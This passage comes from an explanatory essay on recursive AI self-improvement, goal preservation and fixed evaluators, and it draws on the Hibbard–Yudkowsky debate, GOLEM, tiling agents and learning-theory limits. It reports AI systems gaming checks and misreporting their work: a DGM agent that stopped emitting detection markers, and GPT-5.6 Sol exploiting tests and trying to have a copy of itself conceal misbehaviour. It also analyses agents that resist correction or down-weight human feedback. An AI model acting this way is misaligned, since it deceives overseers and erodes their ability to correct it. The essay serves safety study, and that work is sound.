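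The 9% is probably too high, since it assumes the employees' fourfold estimate is accurate. If research as a whole is less than twice as fast, as Anthropic believes, each of those 16 points added at most about 4%.

The 15% threshold could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, if one counts every stage of training. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough but a gain of 4% still would not. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

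An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if AI begins to accelerate its own development, the acceleration may not last. Suppose a training process has two stages that take ten days each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that stage ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 days to 11, but another tenfold speedup saves less than one more day. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most with parts of the work where results are easy to check, and some of these parts have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can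 become at most twice as fast.

Better algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers. Some recent improvements have helped much more in very large training runs than in small ones, so a company with a fixed supply of chips could run out of ways to use new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimizing algorithms but not at most other work. The AI would then get better at improving itself, while people outside the company would see much less of the benefit.

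### Why a rising share is not enough

Suppose the parcel firm's programmers used to write the planner's modules by hand and now leave a quarter of the work to a language model. If the new modules are no better and testing takes as long as before, the planner won't improve any faster. Even if it does improve faster, and the firm can delegate more each year because its supplier keeps releasing better models, the planner's gains have contributed nothing to those models, whose improvement comes from outside the loop.

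AI companies make the AI they use, so a self-improvement loop is possible. But the computing power they use to train models has grown four- or fivefold a year for a long time, and their staff has also grown quickly. Claude might have become good enough to lead 26% of the work mostly because of this growth.

The share of work is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast if nothing else slowed it down, but in practice something usually does. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time. The index also can't go above 100%, so once AI leads everything, it can't show whether research is speeding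 up or stalling.

Different patterns in the data would support different claims:

| Pattern | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Models do a growing share of the work | People delegate more |
| With the same staff, computers and starting code, teams get further with the newer model | The improver is better |
| A new model turns out worse if its training leaves out what earlier models contributed | Part of the gain came from the loop, so the process is strong |
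| Progress speeds up while staff and computing power stay the same | The acceleration sustains itself |

Anthropic's test with the training code fits the second pattern, although it covers only one well-defined kind of work and measures the model working without people. There is less evidence for the third pattern, but one Anthropic demonstration comes close. Its agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and people supplied the problem and the scoring. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. This shows that models can find better training methods, but the method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

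A company could look for the third pattern by listing the changes between two of its models, marking those AI found, and training smaller versions without those changes. It would have to decide how to treat ideas that people and models found together, which by now may be most of them. Cunningham and colleagues name the share of technical advances produced by AI as one of the biggest unknowns. They also call for randomized trials that measure how much extra research a more capable model makes possible. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

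Much of the relevant information is confidential. Anthropic gave outside evaluators extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it.

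## Risks when the top level stays fixed

A system whose goal, score or selection rule never changes can keep getting more powerful, as Hyperagents did. Zhang and colleagues also mention programs that became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against themselves, using fixed learning algorithms that people had designed.

A frozen top level determines what the system selects for, and every improvement in the lower layers makes the system better at getting it. The parcel firm's score, for example, rewards a planner for skipping the remote villages. Suppose the first forty versions can only reorder stops, so every lower score is a real saving, and version 41 is the first that can leave the villages out. The score is flawed from the start, but the flaw does no harm until version 41 can exploit it.

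### The dispute over hard-wired happiness

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines a fixed goal of this kind. People would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward these machines and unhappiness would punish them. Hibbard preferred this to laws restricting what machines may do, because he wanted the machines to desire human happiness.

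Yudkowsky quoted the proposal as an example of a mistake in a draft chapter on the risks of AI. He asked whether a superintelligence with these values would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected, and the two argued by email in June 2006. Hibbard thought anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, which would certainly not mistake a smiley face for a happy person.

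Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a human smile because the images contain different pixels, but nothing in the images determines whether they belong in the same category. In his example, an AI learns from fifteen pictures: three human smiles labelled as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled as bad. It then sees eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. "Human smiles are good" and "anything smile-shaped is good" both fit all fifteen original pictures, and they give different answers only for the smiley faces.

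More intelligence doesn't help a system choose between these rules, because both fit the data. Yudkowsky compared this to a well-known story about an army neural network that learned to detect cloudy days instead of camouflaged tanks. He argued that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if trained on the same photographs. The programmers would have called a tank detector stupid if they had wanted a weather detector.

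Yudkowsky also explained why the trainers might not notice in time. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so the trainers never get a chance to correct it for making them. By the time it can, he wrote, their "frantic frowns" would be far outweighed by a vast number of smiley faces.

Hibbard called this scenario inconsistent because it assumes a system intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human. People agree almost unanimously about what a human is. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them.

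This reply seems to fail for the 2001 design. A superintelligence would surely learn what people mean by happiness, but that knowledge would be in the lower layers, and the hard-wired recognizer would still give out the rewards. It could therefore know that nobody wants smiley faces and still produce them. The scenario is consistent because the lower layers have become intelligent while the recognizer has stayed the same.

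Hibbard had already given up hard-wired recognition in a 2004 paper. He proposed that one set of learning processes should keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and be rewarded when the humans it currently recognizes agree with it. Another set would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He suggested that such a machine might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and count this as agreement.

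The later design is better because people can correct a recognizer that is still learning. But the fixed part is now the rule that agreement counts, and somebody still has to specify whose agreement counts and how the machine measures it. An early mistake could also become permanent, because if the machine ever classified the speakers as humans, their approval would help confirm that classification.

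Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger version, and listed six conditions for it. For example, the machine would treat dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy ones, and it would average people's happiness, so that it gained nothing by increasing their number. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong approach altogether. Each condition removes a way for the goal to go wrong, but only one that somebody has thought of. Hibbard didn't believe anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, and he considered his newer ideas only more likely to work.

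### Winning without doing the work

Even a well-chosen goal doesn't help if the top level gets misleading information about how well the lower layers serve that goal. Suppose the parcel firm auctions the right to plan tomorrow's routes. The winning module pays its bid in credits, then earns one credit for every minute of driving it saves, according to the vans' log. One of the two bidders is good at planning. The other is mediocre, but it records 70 minutes of driving as loading time, which the log doesn't count.

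| Module | Minutes really saved | Minutes saved in the log | Highest bid without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Relabeller | 10 | 80 | 80 |

The relabeller bids 61, earns 80 and makes a profit of 19. The good planner can't outbid it without losing money and eventually goes broke. The vans then drive 50 minutes longer than necessary every day, even though the auctioneer has followed its rule perfectly.

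Making bidders pay, as the Hayek machine does, stops modules from profiting by simply exaggerating their scores. If the mediocre module had claimed that it would save 100 minutes and bid 100, without changing the log, it would have earned 10, for a net loss of 90. But a module loses money only if it predicts its score wrongly, and the relabeller's prediction is correct because it has changed what the log records. An auctioneer with some knowledge of vans might have detected the change, but Baum's has none.

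*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes something similar in an experiment that used DGM to fix a fault in the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a very long record of earlier work to read, it tended to write out a command and its result as plain text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, though it hadn't run any.

To detect imitated tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had only imitated a tool. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations and a second point if every call to the model used a tool. Its score was the average over three tasks.

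After 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. For instance, one of its ancestors had tried removing invented tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. The fault was still there, but the check couldn't detect it because the agent had stopped writing the markers, which its instructions prohibited it from changing.

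The change looks like ordinary tidying, since it replaces the markers with a neater format and a code comment describes it as tidying. It is hard to tell whether the language model was trying to cheat. Its intent matters little for selection, because a rule that keeps the highest-scoring agents would select agent 114 over agent 96 either way.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and they found that this kind of gaming was more frequent without that precaution. Hiding the functions was not enough in this case because the agents could edit the code that produced the markers. A system that can't change its evaluator may still be able to change the evidence the evaluator relies on.

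### When the score depends on how one counts cheating

Gaming can also make a score nearly impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task prohibits. METR detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

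| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, though all three are based on the same model behaviour. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts can skew the estimate, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly.

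METR had to use other evidence, including OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. A simple selection rule that kept whichever model passed the most tests would lack such evidence, so it would count undetected cheating as skill and favour models that were better at it. METR also thinks that prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so some of this behaviour may be easier to reduce than to detect.

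### Goals that arise in the lower layers

A module that games a score is still optimizing that score. A lower layer could also come to pursue a different goal that happened to correlate with high scores while the system was selecting it. Researchers often call this problem inner misalignment.

Evolution is the usual example. It has always selected whatever survives and reproduces, but the animals it produced have other goals. In a passage that Hibbard quoted to Yudkowsky, Baum describes them as learners with innate rewards, such as avoiding pain, eating when hungry and wanting their parents' approval. These goals helped their ancestors reproduce, but in a different environment they can work against survival or reproduction, as when people eat too much sugar or use contraception.

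The same could happen in the parcel firm. On the 200 stored days, plans that kept the vans close to the depot were usually faster, so the program might select a module whose goal is to keep vans close to the depot. If the firm later opened a second depot, the module would still pursue that goal, and a more capable module would do so more effectively. A fixed rule that tested the planner on new days could catch this problem, but it would have more trouble with a module that could tell a test from a real delivery day and behaved well only in tests.

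The analogy with evolution is limited because engineers can at least try to inspect a program's internals to find out its goals, and evolution has no equivalent way to check an animal's. Engineers can also choose the test days so that staying close to the depot is often a bad idea.

Current models show some evidence of the abilities that would make such goals hard to detect. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This doesn't show that the model has lasting goals of its own, and METR was mainly testing its capabilities.

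METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, because this suggested OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A selection rule that rejects every model caught misbehaving can produce either well-behaved models or models that are good at hiding misbehaviour, and the number of detected incidents looks the same in both cases.

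A top level also has little power if it can only choose between similar proposals. Suppose one module writes all the route plans and always submits two that keep the vans close to the depot. The auctioneer still makes the final choice, but it can't choose a plan that sends the vans farther out because the module never submits one.

### Mistakes that only outsiders can fix

Suppose a programming error makes the parcel firm's rule record zero driving hours for any day on which the planner crashes. The first version that crashes on all 200 days gets a total of zero, and no working planner can beat it. The log-reading module may detect the error and propose a corrected rule. But the proposal will fail if it is evaluated under the old rule, because a correct total is higher than zero.

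A test that limits capability only stops further progress, but a wrong rule or goal can make every later version worse. The fixed part may also become wrong over time, even if its designers made no mistake. Hibbard gave up hard-wired recognition partly because people might one day change their physical form, and a recognizer trained on today's faces might no longer identify them as human.

People outside the system can correct such mistakes if they notice them and still have control, so it matters a great deal whether the owners can change a rule that the system can't. They may also have limited time, because in Yudkowsky's scenario the mistake shows only once the machine is powerful enough to act on it. By then, the machine may also have a reason to resist correction, since the corrected version would be worse when judged by its original goal.

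### The case for a fixed evaluator

The main argument for a fixed top level is that people can check it. The parcel firm's rule for comparing two totals is one line long, and a programmer can read it, test it and be fairly sure what it will do in ten years. Nobody can do that with a language model that has billions of parameters and changes every month.

This argument applies better to selection rules than to goals. "Keep the version with the lower total" is simple because it leaves out how to calculate the total. Hibbard's recognizer of human happiness would also have been fixed, but it would have been a large trained system, and people would have learned very little by reading it. A fixed evaluator becomes harder to inspect as it has to include more of what people care about.

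A fixed evaluator also provides an independent check. In Zhou and colleagues' framework, a self-improving robot has a verification stage that decides which changes to keep, and the robot may rewrite this stage too. If the stage judged its own revisions, it could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. A separate evaluator that the robot can't alter, taken from their test for recursive gain, therefore judges these revisions.

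Their evaluator acquires new tasks as the robot meets them, but only from outside. If the parcel firm added 50 snowy days to its 200 stored ones, it could no longer compare old and new scores directly. It would have to run its earlier planners on all 250 days or compare planners on only the original 200. Either way, it could improve the test without letting the planner choose what counts as success. Adding cases this way also answers part of the objection about uncorrectable mistakes, provided the people who extend the test are competent and notice what is missing.

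*Darwin Godel Machine* suggests exploring whether a fixed part of a self-improving system could evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. Such a part could be useful even with much less knowledge than the rest, because recognizing that a planner has stopped delivering parcels is easier than planning the routes. However, Agent 114 shows why the fixed part would need evidence the rest of the system could not edit.

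An evaluator that is independent of the AI may still depend on the AI's developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post. METR states that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on this evaluation as formal oversight.

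### Goertzel's GOLEM

Ben Goertzel proposed a complete design around a fixed evaluator. He had been working since at least 2008 on what he calls "goal drift", the problem of preserving an AI's goals while it repeatedly modifies itself (Goertzel, 2008). *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, a framework that engineers could put around many kinds of AI system. Goertzel argues informally that it may be able to keep its original goals while becoming radically more intelligent.

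An earlier blog post, *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (Goertzel, 2010), describes what appears to be a forerunner of GOLEM. The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent who keeps reminding it of its goals. The design has seven parts:

| Part | Task | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Rates how well any possible future would fulfil the goal | No, it is outside the system |
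| History | Stores past states, actions and observations | It only grows |
| Operating program | Decides what the system does | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Tester | Rates predictors by how well they would have predicted the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the searcher to find better searchers, predictors and operating programs | No |

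The metaprogram chooses the operating program with the highest expected rating. Suppose the predictor gives program A a 90% chance of a future that the evaluator rates 10 and a 10% chance of one rated 0. It gives program B a 60% chance of a future rated 12 and a 40% chance of one rated 2. The expected ratings are 9 for A and 8 for B, so the metaprogram runs A.

The goal also includes preserving this arrangement. If a program would probably tamper with the evaluator, the evaluator gives the resulting futures a low rating, and the metaprogram selects something else. The system can still replace the three parts that do most of the thinking any number of times. In this respect, GOLEM resembles Baum's idea of a simple, permanent top level over layers that keep improving, although its evaluator needs to contain far more knowledge than an auctioneer.

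In 2010, Goertzel conjectured that one could prove that such a system keeps its architecture while it pursues its goal, but he had only part of a proof. He had to assume that the goal evaluator works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. These assumptions exclude much of what could go wrong. For example, if the goal evaluator were Hibbard's hard-wired recognizer and it gave a high rating to a galaxy full of smiley faces, the first assumption would be false, and GOLEM would pursue that future as persistently as any other.

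The predictor is another weak point. The tester evaluates it only on past events, which may include no attempt to tamper with the evaluator or do anything else that was previously beyond the system's power. Two predictors could therefore have equally good records but make different predictions in the cases that matter most. This is the same problem Yudkowsky describes with the fifteen pictures.

One of Goertzel's readers, Tim Tyler, wanted a proof that the system wouldn't "wirehead" itself, that is, obtain high ratings directly instead of achieving its goal. Goertzel answered that it could do this only by changing its architecture or its evaluator, which the theorem would rule out. But agent 114 changed neither the DGM's selection rule nor its checking functions. If GOLEM's predictor learned to forecast what the sensors will record instead of what will happen, a program that interfered with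 the sensors could get an excellent rating. Rating predicted futures still offers some protection, because a predictor that accounted for the interference could forecast the real result, and the evaluator could then give the program a low rating.

Goertzel thought the evaluator was the hardest problem. An evaluator with the same architecture as the rest of the system would need its own evaluator, a "Chinese Grandparent", and the series would have to end with something different, such as a person or hard-wired code. Another reader, Bob Mottram, objected that any goal more elaborate than survival must eventually break down in a changing world. Goertzel tended to agree about the very long run, but thought designs for the medium term were still worth having.

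He therefore wanted an evaluator that could update the details of its goal while preserving the goal's spirit, which he admitted is very subjective. One possibility was to base the evaluator on humanity's combined wishes. But a superhuman AI would influence what people want, so he expected such a system to move away from humanity's original goals in an unpredictable direction, even if its architecture never changed.

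## Risks when the system can rewrite its top level

GOLEM keeps its goal because its architecture stops it from replacing the goal evaluator. Some researchers expect a capable system to keep its goal even without such a barrier. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) restates his main reason: an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions also pursue that goal.

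Suppose the parcel firm's program could replace its goal of delivering parcels on time with the goal of saving fuel. It would have to evaluate the change by its present goal. A successor designed only to save fuel would leave more parcels in the depot, so the program would rate the replacement as worse. Schmidhuber came to the same conclusion about the Gödel machine. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, quotes his view that the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is "useful according to the present utility function".

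The argument holds only if a system judges the future by its present goal, and Everitt and colleagues showed how designers could easily build a system that doesn't.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

In their model, an agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at every step. A utility one step later counts for only a fraction γ of the same utility now. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also the utility function it will have from then on, which can be the one it already has. What it chooses depends on how it calculates the value Q of an option:

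| Agent | Value of an option |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Q = E[u_new + γ · V(old policy)] |
| Ignorant | Q = E[u_old + γ · V(old policy)] |
| Realistic | Q = E[u_old + γ · V(new policy)] |

E is the expected value, u_old is the agent's present utility function, and u_new is the one the option would install. V is the value of all later steps, assuming either that the agent keeps acting as it does now (old policy) or that it acts as it would after the change (new policy). The hedonistic agent judges each later step by the utility function it will have at that point, while the other two always use u_old.

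Suppose the parcel planner's utility is the share of parcels that arrive on time each day, and γ is 0.9. If the planner keeps this utility function, it expects a share of 0.8 every day. It could instead install a function that always returns 1. Today's routes are already planned, so today's share would still be 0.8, but from tomorrow the planner would have no reason to plan well and the share would drop to 0.1.

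| Planner | Value of keeping the function | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Change |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Keep |

The hedonistic planner expects a utility of 1 every day, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant planner assumes that it will go on planning as before, so the change seems to make no difference. Only the realistic planner bases its estimate on what will happen to the parcels. It expects a utility of 0.8 today and 0.1 on each later day, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7.

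Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each case. Theorem 14 shows that always installing a utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it enter a command to reset its utility function. Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function.

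The proof of Theorem 16 compares two options that differ only in the policy they install. If one installs a policy that would act badly after some observation, the agent could take the same action today and keep its old policy, which does better after that observation and at least as well after all others. Since the model gives every observation some chance of occurring, keeping the old policy has the higher value, so the agent won't install the worse one. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

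Hibbard had proved an earlier version. His Proposition 4 shows that an agent will keep its policy if it chooses its next action and next policy together, as the pair with the highest value. If a different policy were strictly better, it would also have to be strictly better at some later point. But at that point the original policy would pick the best pair available, so no other policy can beat it. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

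Hibbard's result depends on that last assumption. With such a rule, even the ignorant planner above would keep its utility function, because keeping it and changing it both score 8. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard therefore proved only that *some* optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

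### What the theorems take for granted

The most important assumption is that the agent knows what its changes do. Everitt and colleagues assume this in their model and call relaxing it an important next step. Suppose the planner replaces the module that counts late parcels with a faster one that ignores parcels with no recorded deadline. This changes the planner's goal, although the planner never decided to change it and didn't forecast that it would change. A realistic agent with a poor forecast can make much the same mistakes as an ignorant one.

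This fits Goertzel's argument that goals may stay roughly constant in very advanced self-modifying systems but drift in early ones. The theorems support the first half if advanced systems can predict the effects of their changes well. The second half seems plausible because early systems are the most likely to misjudge a change. Early drift is a problem because once a system becomes good at foresight, it will preserve whatever goal it has drifted to by then.

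The theorems also don't establish that the agent stays safe. Theorem 16 covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. The theorem also applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, and it describes a perfect maximizer. Nobody has shown that today's language-model agents maximize any single value function, so the results are better read as describing incentives than as predicting what a particular system will do.

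Hibbard explains that an agent can still improve its predictions under his result, but only by looking back at its history, because it can't use its present predictor to find out that another would forecast better. His framework therefore treats learning as part of the agent's normal operation, separate from self-modification.

Even when the theorems hold, the result isn't entirely reassuring. Everitt and colleagues list three problems with realistic agents:

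- If the designers got the utility function wrong and want to correct it, the agent will resist.
- If the designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.
- If the designers make the agent explore, which usually lowers its expected utility, it may remove the exploration.

A realistic system that is free to rewrite everything could therefore end up with a goal as permanent as Hibbard's hard-wired recognizer of happiness, though here the system itself would keep the goal fixed. It could still change its selection rule and improvement procedure, as long as the changes served that goal.

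### Trusting a successor

A system has the most trouble predicting the effects of a change to itself when the change makes it more intelligent. If it could predict every decision its successor would make, it would have little need for the successor. It therefore has to approve how the successor makes decisions without knowing what those decisions will be.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), using agents that act only on proof. A *tiling* agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with the same goal, which can approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

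Yudkowsky wanted to use proofs because small risks add up over many changes. If each change has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has only about a 5% chance of surviving 300 changes. If the risk is 0.01% per change, it has a 97% chance. Testing on sample problems can rarely show that a risk is that small. With proofs, the risk doesn't add up with each change if the axioms are true, but nothing protects the system if they are false.

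Let T be the formal system in which the agent reasons, for example the standard axioms of arithmetic plus a description of the world. The agent takes an action only if T proves that it serves the goal, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It might reason like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. So whatever action the successor takes, T proves that it serves the goal.
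3. So whatever action the successor takes, it really does serve the goal.

The third step requires T to show that what T proves is true. For each possible action, the agent needs T to prove □X → X, where X is the statement that the action serves the goal and □X means "T proves X". By Löb's theorem, T can prove □X → X only if it can prove X. The agent therefore can't give its successor the general approval that the third step requires, unless T is inconsistent and proves everything.

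Löb's theorem has a short proof. Suppose T proves □X → X, and construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → X. (Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a self-referring sentence.)

1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → X. Because T can verify its own proofs, it proves □L too, and from these two it proves X. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □X.
2. Together with □X → X, this gives □L → X.
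3. But that is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and □L → X, T proves X.

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T1 be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T10 can trust a successor that reasons in T9, which can trust one that reasons in T8. But each successor can prove less than its parent, and the tenth reasons in T, so the sequence has no weaker system for a successor it could trust.

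A more elaborate method lets all generations use the same proof system. It adds a number κ (kappa) of unspecified size. If the system proves a statement about κ, it may conclude that the same statement holds for κ − 1, as long as κ is above zero. An agent whose goal covers the next κ steps can then build a successor whose goal covers the remaining κ − 1. However, the guarantee covers only a finite and unknown number of steps.

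Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered their solutions partial. They extended them to deterministic environments that are partly unknown, but only very crudely to probabilities. Probabilities are harder to work with than proofs because new evidence can lower the probability of something an agent used to believe, while a proved statement stays proved. They also had no good rule for agents with limited computing power. Such agents can't find the best option, and a rule that accepts any good enough option is too weak.

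One reader of the paper's announcement objected that it studied just one of perhaps ten billion equally likely models of future AI, so the work would probably be irrelevant to whatever people eventually built. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere. He argued that describing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power isn't enough to build a chess computer, but someone who can't even describe that is confused about chess. This is a good reason to work on such problems, though it doesn't show that this one will matter for systems that never prove anything about themselves.

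Later work has moved towards agents that reason probabilistically. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block such agents, but he didn't prove that they can trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

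One of their assumptions is that the agent correctly anticipates which choice will be best in the future. *Tiling Without Omniscience* finds that if this is only approximately true, the error carries over to the final result without growing. For example, if the agent misjudges the value of its future choices by up to 0.02, it might see an advantage of up to 0.02 in a modification it should reject. The problem of foresight therefore remains, because the agent can become fully trustworthy only if the error shrinks towards zero as it learns, for all the modifications it could make.

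A permanent proof checker at the top avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to trust the proof searchers below it. The obstacle arises when the system tries to replace the checker. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, prefers work that assumes some "fixed meta level" under which the rest of the AI can still become very powerful. This is Baum's architecture, and the commenter recommends it for safety, because it might make it easier to argue that the AI will have desirable properties.

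### Edits that outgrow the evidence

A system can keep its goal and still become worse at learning. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) analyze how this could happen when a learner can freely expand the range of rules it considers.

Suppose the parcel planner has to predict from a parcel's dispatch time whether the parcel will be late. It fits a curve to past deliveries and predicts "late" wherever the curve is above zero. A straight line can cross zero only once, so the planner can learn rules such as "late after 3 p.m." Each time it allows a more complicated curve, it can fit the past a little better. With 20 deliveries and a polynomial of degree 19, it can fit any pattern of late and punctual parcels, even one produced by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will be right about the 21st delivery.

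The set of rules a learner can choose from is its *hypothesis class*. The usual measure of its flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that rules in the class can fit however the examples are labeled. For polynomials of degree 19 on a line, it is 20.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis classes a self-modifying learner could reach by its own edits must, when combined, have a VC dimension below some finite limit K. Otherwise the learner is no longer guaranteed to learn from a finite number of examples, whatever the data look like. Limiting each class separately is not enough. A planner that considers one rule at a time always has a class of VC dimension zero, but over time it might reach every polynomial, and the combined class would then have infinite VC dimension.

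A standard bound illustrates the effect of K. With *n* examples and a 5% chance of failure, the gap between the error rate on those examples and the true error rate is at most about √((K + 3)/n), leaving out a constant factor. For 1,000 examples:

| K | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the last line guarantees nothing.

Utility and learning are in tension because a more flexible class never fits the available evidence worse. If a system accepts every edit that improves its results on that evidence, each edit may look justified even though together they destroy the guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that this can go on without limit, but their proof assumes a utility function that directly rewards flexibility, which few designers would choose. They add that a system without this reward can also cross the boundary if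 nothing caps its flexibility. That seems right, but it shows only that crossing is possible, not that it should be expected.

A system can also keep learning after it loses the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case bounds predict. Their assumptions include independent examples from a fixed distribution, but an agent that acts in the world and collects its own data rarely gets such examples.

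The proposed *Two-Gate* rule accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions. First, the error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the possible gap from the bound above and τ is a chosen margin. Second, the new hypothesis class must stay inside a fixed family with a limited VC dimension. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ.

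This protection requires a lot of data. With K = 10 and 1,000 validation examples, ε is about 0.11, so the measured error has to fall by more than 22 percentage points before the gate accepts an edit. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 130,000 examples. The rule also limits how many edits the system can make. If its error starts at 30%, the best rule in the permitted family has an error of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten edits. To continue after that, someone has to allow a larger family, which requires more data. The selection rule causes this limit, but a system that removed the rule would also lose the guarantee.

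### Losing the ability to take correction

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) build a broader safety argument on this result. They call a self-modifying agent *teachable* if it can still learn from human correction after any series of changes it is allowed to make. Safety training, written principles and feedback all depend on teachability. Tests of an agent's present behaviour don't establish that it is teachable, because an agent can behave well now and later become much harder to correct.

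One example is a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections. If both start with the same weight and corrections tend to lower the learner's task score, an edit that halves the weight of corrections will look like an improvement. After five such edits, a correction has 1/32 of its original effect. The learner is still competent, its update procedure still runs, and people still send it corrections, but they need about 32 times as many for the same result.

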